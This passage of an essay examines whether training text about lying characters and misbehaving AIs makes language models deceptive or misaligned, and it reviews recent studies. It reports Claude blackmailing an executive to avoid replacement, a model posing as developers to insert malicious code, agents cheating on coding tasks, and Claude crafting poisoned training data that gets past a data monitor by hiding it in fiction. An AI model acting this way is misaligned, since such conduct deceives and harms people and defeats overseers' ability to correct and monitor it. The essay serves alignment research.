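These experiments are much better evidence about cause than anything available for human liars, because the researchers controlled the training text. But they don't isolate deception, since the questions mix it with flattery, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. The researchers also measured only which action the model chose. They have released the models, so others could now use probes to check whether those trained on text about scheming AIs represent deception differently.

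Fiction had the weakest results in the study. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues tested two sets of stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful AI companion. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps mainly because the dilemmas resembled the test questions. The researchers also point out that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and that a model of this size may not be able to apply a lesson from Huck's river journey to a question about its own successor.

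### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a larger and more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training that might hide the effect.

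On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. One test used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to make models deceive the user, and another reasoning model checked the tested models' written reasoning for signs of deception. The model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, for example on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly.

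In several of the conversational tests, training on documents about bad AIs even made the model behave slightly better than training on no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made questions of good behaviour more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

These results cast doubt on using the effect on multiple-choice questions to predict whether a model will deceive a user. A model that has read thousands of documents about how AIs behave in a dilemma may have learned only the expected answer to questions about such dilemmas. The results don't refute Tice and colleagues, however, because OpenAI used fewer documents and added them only after pretraining.

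### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Claude's best-known case of bad behaviour is a test in which it blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced. Steering showed that a representation of desperation could raise or lower the rate of blackmail, but not why the model had such a response available. In May 2026, Anthropic traced the behaviour to science fiction, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

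The technical account is more careful. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. Safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training on difficult tasks.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI.

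They consider the third largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. When a prompt describes an office full of secrets and a threat to the model's existence, they argue, the model treats it as the start of a dramatic story and continues the story. They think the model "most likely" learned from science fiction how AIs behave in such stories.

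In a related test, where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training shaped a character called Claude and left other AI characters closer to what pretraining produced. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

The researchers also tried to change what the model predicted. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behaved well, then gave it ordinary conversational training. The stories didn't involve blackmail or resemble the tests, but the model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without them. In a larger experiment, they combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from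 65% to 19%.

Many of the stories described a character's thoughts as well as its actions, such as how it handled criticism or set limits in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Tice and colleagues got poor results from fiction, but they used different models, stories and tests, so the two findings may not conflict. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and say any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

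Reasons also mattered when the researchers trained on conversations. In three tests that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to do something unethical, it did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers created thousands of similar situations and trained the model on examples of resisting the temptation.

| What the model trained on | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Answers that did the right thing | 15% |
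| Answers that also reasoned about ethics | about 3% |

A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, produced about the same improvement as in the last row. The set contained only 3 million tokens and never put the AI itself in a dilemma, so the model probably learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

### How far the evidence reaches

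The evidence that stories about good behavior helped is convincing, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. To show that science fiction caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without it and find that the model blackmailed people less. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* added text to models that had already been trained on science fiction.

Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to that test. It chose bad actions less often, which supports the general idea that text about AI affects behaviour. But the filter removed most writing about AI, including technical discussions, so the result doesn't show whether fiction in particular matters. OpenAI's researchers ran the blackmail test too, and training on documents about badly behaved AIs didn't make blackmail more common than in the untouched model. This also counts against a simple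 version of the claim, but the untouched model had already been trained on plenty of science fiction, so a few hundred thousand more documents may have made little difference.

The argument against the second explanation also has a gap. Kutasov and colleagues observed that the model's behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well. They infer from this that post-training wasn't the source of the problem. But they ran this experiment only on tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it can't rule out that rewards for completing difficult tasks encouraged blackmail.

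Olson (2026), in *AI's original sin is written into its training*, blames reinforcement learning for AI deception in general. In Olson's main example, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a hacking challenge to an Anthropic model whose safeguards against hacking had been removed. When ordinary methods failed, the model invented identities, posed as software developers to win the trust of a project's volunteers, and tried to insert malicious code. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. Olson argues that training that rewards success by any means will produce such behaviour whatever text the model was trained on.

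Rewards seem to explain why the model persisted with the challenge better than science fiction does. They don't explain as well how it knew that a plausible name and friendly conversation would win people's trust. A model could learn that from spy novels or news reports about fraud, so both explanations could be right about different parts of the same act. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from cheating if its training rewarded cheating.

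Another critic, in the essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, accepts that models act out roles from their training text but thinks they more likely borrow from human characters than from evil AIs. The essay uses "hyperstition" for the idea that stories about bad AIs are self-fulfilling. The critic also considers the evidence Anthropic cites only loosely related to its claim. This objection seems strong. Blackmail over an affair is common in stories about people, and a model could easily learn from them what the blackmailer says, what the victim fears and why the threat only works while the secret is kept. None of the experiments on text about AI changed how many such stories were in the training text.

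The same essay calls the explanation convenient for an AI company, and Futurism accused Anthropic of shifting blame onto the internet. This convenience is a reason to examine the evidence carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the explanation is true.

The test may have encouraged a dramatic response. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told a journalist that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral". A scenario designed to be gripping will probably resemble a thriller, and a model that completes thrillers well is more likely to produce the crime. The model might behave differently in duller situations, though these have produced failures too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

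### Stories that pass the screen

If fiction can improve a model's behaviour, it may also make it worse. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, as part of an exercise to find weaknesses in Anthropic's defences. They had Claude produce training examples meant to corrupt a small experimental model while getting past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses to screen its data. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

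Fiction is hard to screen because a villain's speech in a story harms nobody, and a monitor that rejected every such speech would reject a large share of novels. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary novels are dangerous, because Claude searched specifically for text that would do damage. The researchers never deployed the damaged models. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on web documents about villains, the models didn't become malicious.

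A separate experiment suggests that screening can fail even when a monitor correctly identifies false statements. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares ways of training a model to state the same false claim. One dataset described a world in which the claim was true, and the model trained on it came to represent the claim as true. The model trained on the other dataset learned to state the claim without representing it as true, and became more broadly misaligned.

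The difference resembles the one between a sincere flat-earther and a liar. If this difference holds up, training a model to contradict what it represents as true does more damage than teaching it something false. But a method that scores text for dishonesty and manipulation gave the two datasets similar scores. A simple word-based classifier could distinguish them by their wording, but couldn't identify which would do more harm. The harm depended on how the text related to what the model already represented, which a monitor that uses only the text can't detect.

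### Removing lies or labelling them

Developers who worry about deceptive text could try to filter it out, or keep it and label it. Either choice affects how well a model understands deception, how well people can detect deception in the model, and how the model behaves.

The main drawback of filtering is probably that it weakens a model's understanding. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. A model that had never read about liars might similarly fail to notice that a customer was lying or that an email was part of a scam.

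Filters would also miss the lies that are hardest to recognise. A filter based on vocabulary would remove "Mara lied", which explicitly identifies a lie, and leave Dr Sheppard's account of his evening. The remaining text could contain a higher proportion of lies that nobody exposes. A model trained on it would have less evidence that these statements were false, and might learn to imitate them without representing them as lies.

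The toxicity results suggest that keeping some bad text in the training data could help with detecting deceit, since probes and steering worked better on models trained on more toxic text. If filtering left a model with only a vague, entangled representation of deceit, a probe might miss its lies, and the model could still learn to mislead people if later training rewarded it.

The evidence on conduct is mixed. Removing most text about AI reduced bad choices in Tice and colleagues' models, but adding good examples reduced them far more. These examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so they show both the temptation and how to resist it. The filtered model, which was trained without them, scored higher than the unfiltered model on a personality test for traits such as manipulativeness, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave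 and its answers were closer to random.

Keeping bad text and relying on later correction is also risky. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Further training on helpful and harmless answers made them look much better in standard tests. But the bad behaviour returned when a prompt set up a coding task, even after the most corrective training. Similarly, a model that had read many lies and then learned to be honest might be honest only in situations that resembled its honesty training.

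Labels that identify each kind of training text could make the correction more reliable. Li and colleagues tested two existing methods that mark each training passage as toxic or not, then ask the model for non-toxic text. These methods reduced the toxicity score from 41 to 22 and 19 on one set of prompts, but only from 31 to 28 and 30 on another. Steering the model trained on 10% 4chan data worked better on both sets.

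Explanations may have more effect than labels. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other ways. Training on documents that broke the association between this cheating and being bad in general removed the wider misalignment. So the context in which a model learns about an act can affect what else the model learns from that act.

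Lies would be much harder to label than insults, because someone has to identify the lies first. The position of the label would also matter. If "this speaker is lying" comes before a scene, the model can predict the scene without working out that the speaker is lying, so training rewards it less for tracking the speaker's intent. If the label comes afterwards, the model has to infer the lie from the scene to predict the label. Sheppard supplies something like this later label in Christie's last chapter, when he points out his own omissions.

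On current evidence, it seems better to keep most stories about human liars, since removing them has clear drawbacks and no demonstrated benefit. The case for filtering out text that explains how developers monitor their models is stronger. Tice and colleagues suggest such text could help a model work out when someone is reading its reasoning. But the case for keeping deceptive fiction rests largely on studies of toxic speech and AI characters, so it could easily be wrong.

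### The missing experiment

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would train otherwise identical models on text with and without deceptive characters. But stories about lying contain more false beliefs, more conflicting motives and more words such as "thinks", "wants" and "afraid" than most other text, so removing them would also remove many descriptions of mental states. If a model trained without liars represented Mara's intent poorly, it might just have had too little training on text about mental states.

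The researchers would therefore have to replace the liars. They could start from a large shared body of text, take out as much deception as possible, and add one of three sets of stories:

| Added stories | What happens in the letter story | What the set tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | The letter slips behind the doormat, and Mara sincerely says that nothing came | What a model learns about minds without liars |
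| Lies | Mara pockets the letter and denies that it came | What lies add |
| Explained lies | The same, followed later by an account of what Mara did and why | What an explanation adds |

The sets should match in length, vocabulary, emotional tone, number of false beliefs, number of conflicts between characters and depth of nested mental states. A lie always involves wanting someone to believe something, so the honest stories need this too. For example, Mara could want Tom to believe that she will miss him, which is true.

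Cleaning the shared text would be the hardest part. Surprise parties, feints in football and polite excuses all involve deception, so the researchers would need a clear rule about what to remove. They would also have to check by hand how many lies remained. If there were many, finding no difference between the models would mean little.

The models would have to be fairly large. OLMo 2 7B learned to handle the passages about Ed and his keys only late in pretraining, and not very well, so a model with 13 billion parameters would be a safer choice. Training each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip. Training three versions of each of three models would take at least 180,000 hours, and more with 13 billion parameters. That is expensive but far cheaper than training a leading commercial model.

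The researchers should save copies of each model throughout pretraining and test every copy. They would first use the passages about Ed to check that the models were equally good at tracking false beliefs. If they weren't, the training stories didn't match well enough. Next, they would probe and steer the models on new stories, matched like the versions of the letter story. They would also give each model a character with a motive to lie and see what it writes.

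If stories about liars create the representation of concealed intent, it should appear earlier and more clearly in the models trained on those stories, even though all the models track false beliefs equally well. If a model can build this representation from general representations of beliefs and desires, the models trained on mistakes should do almost as well. They might represent Mara's intent correctly the first time they process a story about a liar.

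Finally, the researchers would give all the models the same post-training and test how often each invented a file after a failed download, with and without a user who could see the failure. They should repeat the test with unfamiliar prompts, in case post-training had only hidden the behaviour. The models trained on stories about liars could deceive users more often, or less often because post-training had something clearer to suppress. Judging by the toxicity results, they would probably lie more before post-training and less after it, but nobody has tested this.
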